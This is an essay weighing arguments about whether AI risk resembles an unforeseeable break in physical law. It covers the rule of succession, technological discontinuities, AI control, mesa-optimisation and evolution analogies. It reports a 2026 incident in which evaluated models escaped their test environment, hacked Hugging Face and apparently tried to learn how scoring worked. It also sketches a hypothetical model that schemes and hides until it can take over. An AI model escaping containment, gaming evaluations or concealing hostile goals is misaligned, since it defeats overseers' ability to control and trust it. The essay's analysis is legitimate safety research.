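The sceptic's version does refute one bad argument, that people should prepare for anything they can't rule out. Nobody can strictly rule out the end of gravity, but preparing for it would be silly. An AI safety researcher made the same point online when someone argued that past trends are unreliable, so AI might suddenly leap to human level. He replied that we also can't rule out that we live in a simulation whose operator will shut it off unless we build a tower to the moon. That possibility is no reason to build the tower. He wanted a positive reason to think the leap was likely. He wasn't dismissing AI risk, which he researched himself.

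The sceptic needs more than this to conclude that AI deserves no preparation. Both cases are conceivable and neither has happened, but plenty of things with those features deserved attention. Before July 1945 nobody had set off a nuclear explosion, yet physicists had good reasons to expect that one was possible. The argument therefore fails Bartha's first condition, because the shared features aren't why it is sensible to ignore the end of gravity.

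People have two better reasons to ignore the possibility of gravity switching off. They are sure that it won't happen, and they could do nothing useful about it if it did. Anyone who wants to ignore AI risk in the same way has to show that at least one of these reasons applies to AI risk too.

### Why nobody expects gravity to fail

It's tempting to say that people trust gravity because it has never failed. Laplace's rule of succession puts a number on that kind of trust. Suppose that gravity has a fixed but unknown chance *p* of failing on any given day, that the days are independent, and that at the outset every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of *n* uneventful days in a row is then the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* over all those values, which is 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + *m* uneventful days is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing that by 1/(*n*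 + 1) gives the chance that *m* more uneventful days follow the first *n*, and subtracting the result from 1 gives:

*chance of a first failure in the next m days = m ÷ (n + m + 1)*

With a record of 10,000 years, or 3,650,000 days, the chance that gravity fails in the coming year is 365 ÷ 3,650,366, or about 1 in 10,000. For the coming century it is about 1%. Nobody believes the risk is that high, and anyone who did would have to treat it as an emergency.

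A longer record lowers the estimated chance of gravity switching off. The Earth has orbited the sun for about 4.5 billion years, which puts the chance for the coming year at about 1 in 4.5 billion. But nobody observed most of that period, and scientists infer the longer record partly from physical theory, so the estimate no longer rests on counting alone. Nobody would be left to record a failure, either, as with a technology that wiped out humanity.

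When Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise in 1814, he added that the odds of another sunrise are far higher than the rule gives for someone who understands what makes day follow night. We likewise have more reason to expect gravity to continue than its past record alone. One theory accounts for falling apples, tides, the orbits of planets and the slowing of clocks near heavy bodies, and it contains nothing that could switch gravity off. Physicists have also bounced lasers off mirrors on the Moon to check whether the strength of gravity is changing, and have found no change to within about one part in a trillion per year.

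The theory is also a generalisation from the past, but it has passed many different tests that it could have failed, whereas the rule of succession is applied to ten thousand years of the same test repeated every morning.

Counting past years works even less well for AI. Researchers usually date their field to a workshop in 1956. Seventy years have passed since then without AI wiping out humanity, so the rule gives a chance of 30 ÷ 101, or about 30%, that it will do so in the next 30 years. This result doesn't support worries about AI, because the rule also gives a chance of about 30% for instant noodles, which went on sale in 1958. The calculation leaves out what AI or noodles can do and how much AI has changed since 1956. The seventy years don't offer sceptics much reassurance either, since AI systems were far too weak to threaten anyone for nearly all of that time.

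People can ignore the number for noodles because they know what noodles are and how they affect the body. They have no established theory that justifies ignoring the number for AI. In his talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel (2018) questioned many of the arguments for alarm, but accepted that machines able to do everything humans can do seem at least physically possible. Human brains are physical objects that already do all of these things, so it would be odd if physics ruled out such machines. Their possibility doesn't make a catastrophe likely, but the sceptic needs to show that the probability is close to zero, and that takes an argument about AI itself.

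### A physical law on the worrier's side

Some worriers also appeal to physics. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his argument premise by premise. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible, and controlling such an AI forever would require a "perpetual safety machine". Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it bug-free for a hundred years or more. Nobody has done that with complex software. Mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour can't give complete certainty, especially if the program rewrites itself, because it could store parts of its code outside the system that people had checked.

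The comparison makes this argument sound more certain than it is. The laws of thermodynamics rule out every perpetual motion machine, so we can reject a new one without examining its design. The premise about software rests on a track record, not a law. That record may be very good, but it is the same kind of evidence as ten thousand years of uneventful mornings. Yampolskiy's point about self-modifying programs is stronger because it gives a reason why checking might fail, but it applies only to systems that can change themselves and use external storage.

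Yampolskiy's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because even if nobody can *guarantee* safety forever, the risk could be tiny or enormous. A yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 100,000 adds up to about 0.1% over a century, while a yearly chance of 1 in 100 adds up to about 63%. Safety isn't guaranteed in either case, but it isn't guaranteed for bridges and airliners either, and people use them because the risk is small. Yampolskiy adds that an existential disaster allows no second chance. That is a good reason to demand a much smaller risk from AI, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

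### What a break would do to past experience

The worrier's comparison with gravity rests on a claim that some optimists accept. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) is an interview with an unusually hopeful AI safety researcher. Shah guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90% chance that AI systems would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who focus on humanity's long-term future. He thought so mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would then fail in small ways before they could fail in catastrophic ones, and researchers would fix the causes.

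He also said he would change his mind and think "we're doomed" if the best AI system were below human level one week and far smarter than any human the next. In that case, he thought it would be "basically right" to compare people facing AI with ants facing people. He put the chance of disaster in that scenario at around 70%, perhaps more, but had little confidence in the figure because he couldn't picture what such a world would be like. In a newsletter a few months later, Shah said his biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was over whether progress would be gradual or sudden.

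So Shah largely agrees with the worrier about what a break would do, but disagrees about whether one is coming. The overall risk depends heavily on this. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if progress is gradual and 70% if it is sudden. Someone who gives sudden progress a 5% chance should put the overall risk at 13%, and someone who gives it a 30% chance should put it at 28%. The gravity comparison doesn't help us choose between 5% and 30%, because it only describes what would follow if there were a break.

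The comparison also exaggerates how much past experience would become useless. Even if gravity vanished, some of it would still be useful. Drains and ladders would stop working, but locks, screws and batteries would not. A lesson from the past fails only if it depended on whatever has changed. Shah gave a simple example in the comments on a summary of his interview written by Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers. Someone says that it will probably rain today because it rained yesterday, and a friend points out that yesterday was cloudy and today is sunny. Yesterday's rain is then almost no evidence about today's weather, because its cause is missing. Shah was discussing nuclear rivalry, but the reasoning applies to any inference from past cases.

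For AI, this means asking what each safety lesson depends on. Testing a system before release works only if the system behaves in the test as it will in use. Having a person review its work helps only if the person can understand it. A sufficiently capable AI system might defeat both. Whether withholding the passwords to a bank's computers works depends less on how the system behaves when watched than on whether it can get the passwords some other way. These lessons could therefore fail at different times, and some might not fail at all.

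People who worry about AI and know the field usually make this narrower claim. In *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, an online discussion ("FOOM" is slang for explosive self-improvement), one participant describes an AI system that has been scheming against its developers for several versions. It has stayed hidden, and it has not acted because it was too weak to win. The developers believe that their training works. The first version able to take over is the first real test of their safety work, and if they fail it, they don't get a second chance. This can happen without a jump in the system's abilities, because a small improvement can be enough to make a takeover possible.

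Another participant objected that people who worry about AI treat alignment as either perfect or absent, although nobody talks of "solving" car safety. Cars did become safer gradually, as engineers studied crashes over many decades. But this doesn't answer the story about the scheming AI, because if that AI succeeded, nobody would be left to study what went wrong. A weaker point in the story is its assumption that every earlier version escaped detection. In the interview, Shah said that if AI caused extinction, he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system attempting a similar deception. His interviewers suggested that people might see such failures without recognising them. Shah had no specific argument that this couldn't happen, but he found it strange to suppose that nobody would investigate.

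### Where AI differs from a break in physical law

Several differences between the two cases matter, and they don't all favour the same side.

| | Gravity switching off | Advanced AI | Which argument this weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it about | Nobody is trying to, or knows how | Companies build it on purpose | Mainly the sceptic's, because people are working towards the thing in question |
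| Intermediate versions | None | Weaker systems come first | The worrier's, because people can learn from them |
| Testing | Nobody can rehearse it | Developers can test a system before they release it | The worrier's, unless the system behaves differently in tests |
| Halting | Nobody could stop it | Developers can stop training a system or switch it off | The worrier's, while the system can't prevent it; also the sceptic's, because preparation could help |
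| Physical theory | A well-tested theory gives no way for it to happen | No established theory forbids the feared outcome | The sceptic's |

The fact that people build AI on purpose gives both sides some support. Builders can choose one design over another, and most of them don't want their product to kill them. But they are also working to make AI more capable, whereas nobody is working to weaken gravity. The idea of gravity switching off would seem less absurd if an engineering firm announced good progress towards it.

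Intermediate versions are reassuring only to the extent that tests on weak systems predict how strong ones will behave. Shah debated this with Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, on a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. Shah thought that testing safety methods on less powerful systems would provide a great deal of safety, even though developers would eventually have to move on to more powerful ones. Shlegeris asked him to imagine three AI systems, one as capable as a dog, one as capable as a human, and one as capable as a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. Some methods that control dogs don't work on people, and if a problem arises only in systems beyond human level, developers can't test a solution to it on the dog-level system.

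Shah replied that some problems of motivation would probably show up even before the dog. Both men could be right about different problems. Developers can observe a weak system clumsily pursuing the wrong goal, but not carrying out a plan that only a very strong system could devise. Shlegeris himself said that results from weaker systems would be "definitely somewhat helpful", whereas in the gravity comparison earlier experience is no help at all.

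The sceptic's second reason for ignoring the possibility that gravity will switch off is that preparation would be useless, since no shelter could protect anyone. But people can prepare for dangerous AI by improving the tests, deciding in advance which results should stop a project, and making sure that the off switch works. A sceptic who points out that AI systems can be tested and halted gives a reason to fear AI less than a break in physical law, but also a reason to prepare for it.

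### Thresholds that obey constant laws

A sudden change doesn't require the laws of nature to break. In a nuclear chain reaction, splitting atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms, which release more neutrons. What happens depends on the average number of new splits that each split causes. The physics is the same whether that number is slightly below 1 or slightly above it, but the results are very different after 1,000 generations:

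| New splits caused by each split | Size of the reaction after 1,000 generations (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.001 | 2.7 |
| 1.01 | 21,000 |

The rows between 0.99 and 1.01 show that the same rules apply throughout, but someone who tried only those two values would see one reaction die out and the other grow about 21,000-fold, and might think the rules had changed. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on disagreements about AI safety, draws the same contrast with two cliffs. One is a true step, with nothing between its two heights. The other is very steep but unbroken, and looks just like the step from far away. Gravity switching off is like the first cliff, while a chain reaction is like the second, which a careful person can climb in small stages.

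Enrico Fermi's team worked in small steps when they started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942. An assistant pulled out a control rod a little at a time, and after each step Fermi compared the neutron count with his prediction. Physicists who understood the same theory could still make mistakes by moving too fast. In 1946 Louis Slotin was holding up part of a metal shell around a plutonium core with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, the shell closed, and the reaction surged before he could pull the shell apart. He died of radiation sickness nine days later.

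For someone who worries that AI will change abruptly, thresholds are a better comparison than gravity switching off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls them the most compelling argument for future jumps in AI capability, though it considers the specific proposals for how such jumps might happen unlikely. One such proposal is that AI systems might suddenly gain new abilities once their reasoning becomes coherent enough. The paper also describes a milder case that researchers have already seen, in which asking a language model to write out its reasoning step by step improves its answers only if the model is above a certain size. Performance with written-out reasoning rises smoothly as models get larger, and the apparent jump comes at the size where this method overtakes asking for the answer directly.

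The same could be true of the danger from AI. If a system's ability to get around its safeguards rose smoothly and the safeguards improved more slowly, the system would eventually overtake them. People could then no longer stop it, even though its abilities had not jumped. Evidence that AI improves smoothly would therefore not rule out a sudden loss of control. Fermi could approach his threshold safely because he knew which number to watch and what would happen when it passed 1. AI developers can also move in small steps, but they have no agreed way to measure how close they are to the threshold.

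## Is AI progress gradual enough for lessons from earlier systems to carry over?

Fermi could learn from each small movement of the control rod because the next one changed the reactor only slightly. AI developers can learn from their current systems in the same way only if the next ones are not very different. Evidence about this comes from how often other technologies have jumped ahead of their trends and from how AI has improved in recent years. But gradual progress alone isn't enough to make AI safe, because people also have to notice failures and fix their causes.

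### Two pictures of how advanced AI arrives

In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ben Garfinkel contrasted two ways AI might reach and then surpass human ability. In the first, which he called the "brain in a box", AI systems each do a few narrow things and the world changes little, until one laboratory suddenly has a single system that can do everything a person can, and soon far more. In the second, AI systems gradually take on more kinds of task and do them better, so people have years of experience with nearly human-level systems before any system matches humans at everything.

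In an interview, Garfinkel put the chance of a very large jump at under 10%. He explained in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he had recorded the interview about a year before its release.

Smooth progress would make AI safer only if several other things were also true:

- Forecasts work. If abilities follow a trend, people can tell roughly what systems will be able to do in a year or two and prepare for it.
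- Small failures come first. A flaw that would be catastrophic in a powerful system causes harm that people can survive while the system is still weak.
- Researchers can try fixes on weaker systems and see which ones still work on the next.
- AI tools help. Systems just short of the dangerous level can look for flaws, monitor other systems and do safety research.

If a highly capable AI appeared suddenly, as in the "brain in a box" scenario, all of this would fail at once, because nobody would have had a slightly weaker system to learn from. If progress is smooth, one part can fail while the others still hold.

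Garfinkel was running the Centre for the Governance of AI when he returned to the subject in a GPT-4-era interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*. He compared AI with the spread of farming and with industrialisation, and doubted that people living through either could have done much about its long-term effects, because societies that held back lost out to those that didn't. He thought AI systems getting out of control was a different kind of danger, since neither of the earlier revolutions threatened an acute catastrophe of that sort. If so, those revolutions offer few lessons about loss of control, however gradually AI arrives.

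### What Shah's estimate covered, and what he thinks now

Shah's 2019 estimate of about 90% covered only extinction caused by AI systems working against people. It left out other ways of losing control, such as one he mentioned to AI Impacts, in which people lose all say in the economy by slowly handing it over to AI systems that never deceive them. The estimate was also his view before he took other researchers' opinions into account.

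Shah also knew that others would dispute his expectation that developers would fix the cause of a failure. They expected developers to "hack around" it, hiding the symptom and releasing the system again. His evidence was the large amount of research on fairness that followed once people noticed that AI systems were treating some groups unfairly. Developers kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that researchers respond to a failure they have noticed, but it is less helpful for failures that would be too harmful for society to live with while the research went on.

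By December 2025 Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Shah told 80,000 Hours that catastrophic misalignment was plausible enough to justify a lot of work to prevent it, but that he had seen no argument that made him expect it by default. He still thought many of the underlying problems would show up in advance and that researchers could make progress on them.

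However, he took little comfort from how well current models behave. He had first worried about systems whose arguments people can't follow or whose reasoning is too alien to monitor, and he said current systems were basically not like that. Success with them was therefore not much evidence about those problems.

In the interview highlights that Wiblin published, Shah also distinguished between what a model can do and what it tends to do. He thought the next model was unlikely to be far more capable than expected. But he said that a model's tendency to do bad things could change a lot between versions, because small changes late in training can have large effects on it. On this view, developers can use this year's model to predict what next year's will be able to do, but they have to test the new model to learn how it tends to behave.

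### How often technologies have jumped

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, looked for abrupt jumps in the history of technology to get a baseline for AI. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) describes their method. They collected inventions that seemed abrupt, found a measurable quantity that each had improved, and worked out how fast it had been improving before. They then calculated how many years ahead of that trend each advance came.

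Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has gained 200, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years early. The researchers called a jump of at least 10 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a definite break from it.

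The study examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had a jump equal to a century or more. Many of those trends were too short or noisy for the jump to mean much. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events accounted for all of these jumps, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons and a new type of superconductor.

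The researchers had picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so 32% is something like an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate investigation, found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. Comparing the two counts there, the person who made the second supposed that only a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would leave 4 in 50, or 8%.

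Estimates of the chance of a sudden jump in AI depend on whether past jumps are measured by how often they occurred or by how much progress they contributed. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that an average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, but that about 14% of all the progress in an average trend came from such jumps. The share of progress seems the better guide for AI, which may improve as much in the next decade as older technologies did in centuries. It gives a much higher chance of a jump in that decade than the roughly 1% implied by the yearly rate.

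Whether a technology jumped also depends on what people measure. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which put them some 7,000 years ahead of the trend, but they weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion of a given size, although the evidence on cost is weak. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend in speed for a short message. But it sent words so slowly that a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

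Some of the jumps came from steady progress that reached a threshold. Early aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year, but they couldn't compete with ocean liners until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace pointed out that anyone who had compared the trends for rockets and aeroplanes could likewise have foreseen the jump that came with intercontinental missiles in 1957, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent.

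The study included only two trends in AI, which Grace herself noted isn't very many, and neither showed a sudden jump. The strength of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, a program that made a famous advance in recognising images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

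Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The pace has since held steady. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

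AI Impacts wouldn't have counted the change of pace in 2024 as a jump. If progress had previously been about 8 points a year, the roughly 36 points gained between April 2024 and September 2026 would have taken about four and a half years at that pace. That puts AI about two years ahead of the old trend, a lead it gained over many releases. However, Grace found that sharp changes of pace tended to go with jumps, based on a quick look that she thought needed checking. In 14 of the 15 trends that had a sharp change of pace, at least one such change coincided with a jump.

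A single test can give a very different impression. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments where the player has to work out what to do. People can solve all of them, but the best AI system at the time scored 0.5%. According to the foundation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard set-up, which it uses to compare models on equal terms. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a set-up that included features designed by OpenAI, so comparing that score with March's 0.5% would exaggerate the progress.

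### How steady progress can look like a leap

The two records are compatible. For example, a task might have 50 steps that must all go right, and an AI system's error rate on each step might halve with every new version.

| Version | Errors per step | Chance of finishing all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.625% | 73% |

The error rate falls by the same proportion with each version, yet the system goes from almost never finishing to usually finishing within a few versions. This is only an illustration, and the scores on ARC-AGI-3 may have risen for other reasons too. Test designers often look for tasks that current systems fail, so scores start near zero. Once the test is public, developers have a reason to work on whatever it measures.

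An index built from many tests hides leaps like these, because different tests have them at different times. The smooth index is therefore good evidence that people can forecast AI's general ability a year or so ahead, but weaker evidence that they can forecast when a system will first be able to do one particular dangerous thing. Many feared acts, such as a major cyberattack with no human help, take a long series of steps. Developers who count only completed attacks will see almost nothing until shortly before the attacks start to succeed. They may notice the progress earlier if they measure the separate steps, as an observer of rocket speeds could have in the 1950s.

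Progress can also be smooth but too fast for people to apply lessons from earlier systems. Shah expects that if AI systems take over AI research, progress will stay fairly smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it. But the labour would grow enormously, so progress would be very fast in calendar time. He expects the change to take years, not months, and thinks safety research could largely keep up because the same AI systems could do it. He is less hopeful about governance, which takes different skills and people may not want to hand to AI. Passing a law or negotiating a treaty would still take roughly as long as it did before.

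### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 tested the claim that small failures come first and that people learn from them. OpenAI was evaluating how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got around those controls and broke into parts of its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It attributed the incident mainly to a highly capable model used only for internal research. It had also reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation. METR, an independent research group, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack. It judged that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

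Small failures preceded the Hugging Face intrusion, so in this case the dangerous behaviour had precedents. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI traced the behaviour back to more than two months before the attack and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. The attack was far short of a catastrophe, so it can serve as a warning sign of worse failures.

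The next part of the argument held up much less well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and failed to act on them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI says it did not find until 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers. In 2019 Shah had disagreed with people who expected developers to treat the symptom and carry on, but in the weeks before the attack OpenAI often failed to treat even the symptom.

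After the attack, OpenAI published a technical report, asked outsiders to investigate and paused some of its training. But it asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings in the preceding weeks therefore rests on OpenAI's own report. A company has little reason to invent such failures, but it might leave some out.

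One incident can't show how developers in general behave, but it does suggest that a well-publicized failure with an outside victim gets far more attention than one that appears only in a company's own records. The argument from gradual progress holds only if developers act on both kinds of failure. None of this required a sudden jump in ability. If a flaw is hard to fix, or a flawed system is useful enough that people keep running it, accidents could get worse for years even while AI improves smoothly.

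### A system that waits

The scheming AI described earlier, which stays hidden until it is strong enough to win, is a harder case because it would produce no small failures to notice. This can happen even if ability grows gradually. Suppose a system has a goal its developers would oppose, and it would lose four times as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding. It should then act only if its chance of success is above 80%, where the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). If that chance rises steadily from 45% to 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% over five versions, developers will see four versions that behave perfectly and a fifth that tries to take over.

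The example assumes that the system accurately judges its chances of success. A system that overrates them will act too early and warn people. If 1,000 copies are running and each has an independent 1% chance of making that mistake, at least one is almost certain to make it. But copies of one model have the same training and may all make the same judgement, so 1,000 copies might provide little more warning than one. The agents in the July attack were also exchanging messages, so their decisions to join it were hardly independent.

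Shah accepts that a system might do nothing suspicious until it has the power to succeed, and that safety methods have to keep working past that point. But he doubts that training will produce such patience by default. Developers were training models on tasks that lasted perhaps a week or a month at most, so he would expect a model that learns to cheat to do whatever raises its score within that time. Planning a takeover requires much longer-term goals. This is a good reason to think that a system that patiently hides its intentions is not the most likely result, but the argument would be weaker if developers trained models on longer tasks. Shah also concedes that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones.

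Others expect a sharper break. In June 2026, a researcher from the AI safety nonprofit Resolution told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling such models could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

Developers can rely less on a system behaving well by asking what it could do if it were hostile and checking whether their safeguards would stop it. Researchers call this approach AI control. Shah expects that in the medium term it will be the main argument for the safety of Google's Gemini models, at least against misalignment when the company uses them internally. Gradual progress helps this approach more than one that relies on good behaviour, because a model's abilities change more predictably between versions than its behaviour does. AI control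 also requires the safeguards to work as intended, and in July OpenAI's safeguards did not keep its agents inside their test environment.

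## How much does human evolution tell us about AI?

AI has improved fairly smoothly so far, but some researchers expect a sharp break, partly because of how humans evolved. Natural selection is the only process known to have produced a species that does science, and it did so without a designer. Researchers draw two separate arguments from this. One is that AI might leap ahead in ability, because human ancestors went from making almost nothing to making rockets in a short time by evolutionary standards. The other is that training might give an AI system aims other than the ones its developers rewarded, just as natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, yet produced people who use birth control. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong. For example, AI might improve gradually and still end up with aims its developers didn't intend.

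### The leap in ability

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six million years ago, only a few hundred thousand generations back. According to *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025), matching stretches of the two genomes are about 98.6% identical, and each lineage has gained some 22 million mutations since the split. Most of those mutations are neutral, so the number that made humans good at engineering must be much smaller, though nobody knows exactly which ones they are.

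Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he points out that humans reached the Moon without generations of selection that killed off the worst rocket engineers. Selection had shaped human brains for other tasks, and the abilities carried over. Humans then far outdid every other animal in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. Soares expects some AI system to master physics, bioengineering and psychology in the same way, without specific training for its most skilled feats, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He argues that a system can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, and can then use them almost anywhere.

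Human evolution shows that a blind process can produce general ability, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly AI could improve. The last 100,000 years are a short time in evolution but span about 4,000 human generations. Whether a similar gain in ability would take an AI developer a week or a decade depends on what in AI development corresponds to a generation.

### The gap between reward and goal

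In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues give a careful version of the argument about goals. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Training an AI system is also a search, for settings that make the system score well. If training produces a system that itself searches through plans, then both the training process and the system are optimisers, and their objectives may differ. Developers choose only the objective used in training, and the system's own objective is whatever happened to produce good scores.

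Suppose developers reward an AI agent for reaching doors in mazes where the doors are the only red objects. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn the same reward. In a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, the two agents will go to different places. The developers can't tell which agent they have by watching it in the original mazes.

Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured organisms that spread their genes, and some of those organisms had brains that could plan. But human brains plan for things like food and love, which used to lead to descendants fairly reliably and now often don't. In a footnote, they warn that the comparison probably won't survive intense scrutiny, but call it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

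Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, rely on the comparison more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes the comparison as a cautionary tale for people who think that selecting for friendly behaviour will produce friendly AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but people later invented Oreos, which satisfy the same taste and are unhealthy.

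One objection is that many people want children. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement. They note that sperm banks pay donors, whereas people who wanted above all to spread their genes would pay the banks. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and prevents every illness. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that parents care about their children and not about their genes.

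People don't seem to aim at spreading their genes, but that doesn't show that their goals are unrelated to what selection favoured. There are about eight billion people, so wanting sex, love and children has been a fairly good way to spread genes, even if birth rates are now falling. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that each new technology lets people pursue what they like with less regard for their genes. They fear that AI systems will likewise find substitutes for friendliness that no human would want. The comparison makes it plausible that a system's goals will diverge from its developers' intentions as its options grow, but it doesn't show by how much.

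Soares expects an AI system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. He argues that many kinds of task push a system towards accurate beliefs, whatever it wants, but nothing comparable pushes it towards wanting what its developers want. He adds that people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about reproduction.

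### What corresponds to what

Both arguments depend on what AI training corresponds to in the human case. A typical AI system is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's score on a batch of examples, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the score. Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent is more like natural selection or more like the learning a brain does during one lifetime.

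| In humans | In AI, if training is like natural selection | In AI, if training is like lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' trial and error with designs |
| Genome | Network weights | Code that sets up the network and how it learns |
| Lifetime learning | Learning within a conversation or task | Gradient descent |
| Connections in the brain | Information the network holds while it works | Network weights |
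| Spreading genes | The reward | What developers ultimately want |
| Hunger, pleasure and pain | Goals the network acquires | The reward |

Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, and that human learning corresponds to what a trained model picks up from the text it is given as input. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* argues that gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Selection shaped the brain's layout and its rules for learning, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule, which developers choose.

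If training is like natural selection, birth control shows a system failing to adopt the goal that its training rewarded. If training is more like learning within a lifetime, birth control shows that the reward was a poor stand-in for what the designer wanted. Choosing a better reward might not solve the problem, though, because people don't simply pursue whatever their brains reward. Many avoid heroin, for example, because they expect to enjoy it too much.

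Natural selection also shaped the connections in human brains only indirectly, by changing the genome, which set up a brain that then learned for itself. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, says the genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes, because it has three billion DNA bases and each carries two bits. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly, and a large network has billions or trillions of weights.

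Developers can shape a network in much finer detail than evolution could shape humans through a small genome. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a reason for worry. They think humans evolved to be genuinely honest and friendly partly because the genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is useful. Gradient descent has plenty of room for such a guide, so it could produce a system that only looks honest. This worry is reasonable, but their explanation of human honesty is a guess, and they admit that biologists have no complete theory of how these traits evolved. Their argument also removes some of the support that evolution was supposed to provide. If the two processes differ too much for us to expect AI to become friendly as humans did, we need a separate reason to expect it to develop misaligned goals as humans did.

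### Did culture cause the leap?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that the leap in human abilities has an explanation that doesn't apply to AI. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but most of it is lost when they die. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, each generation could build on the last.

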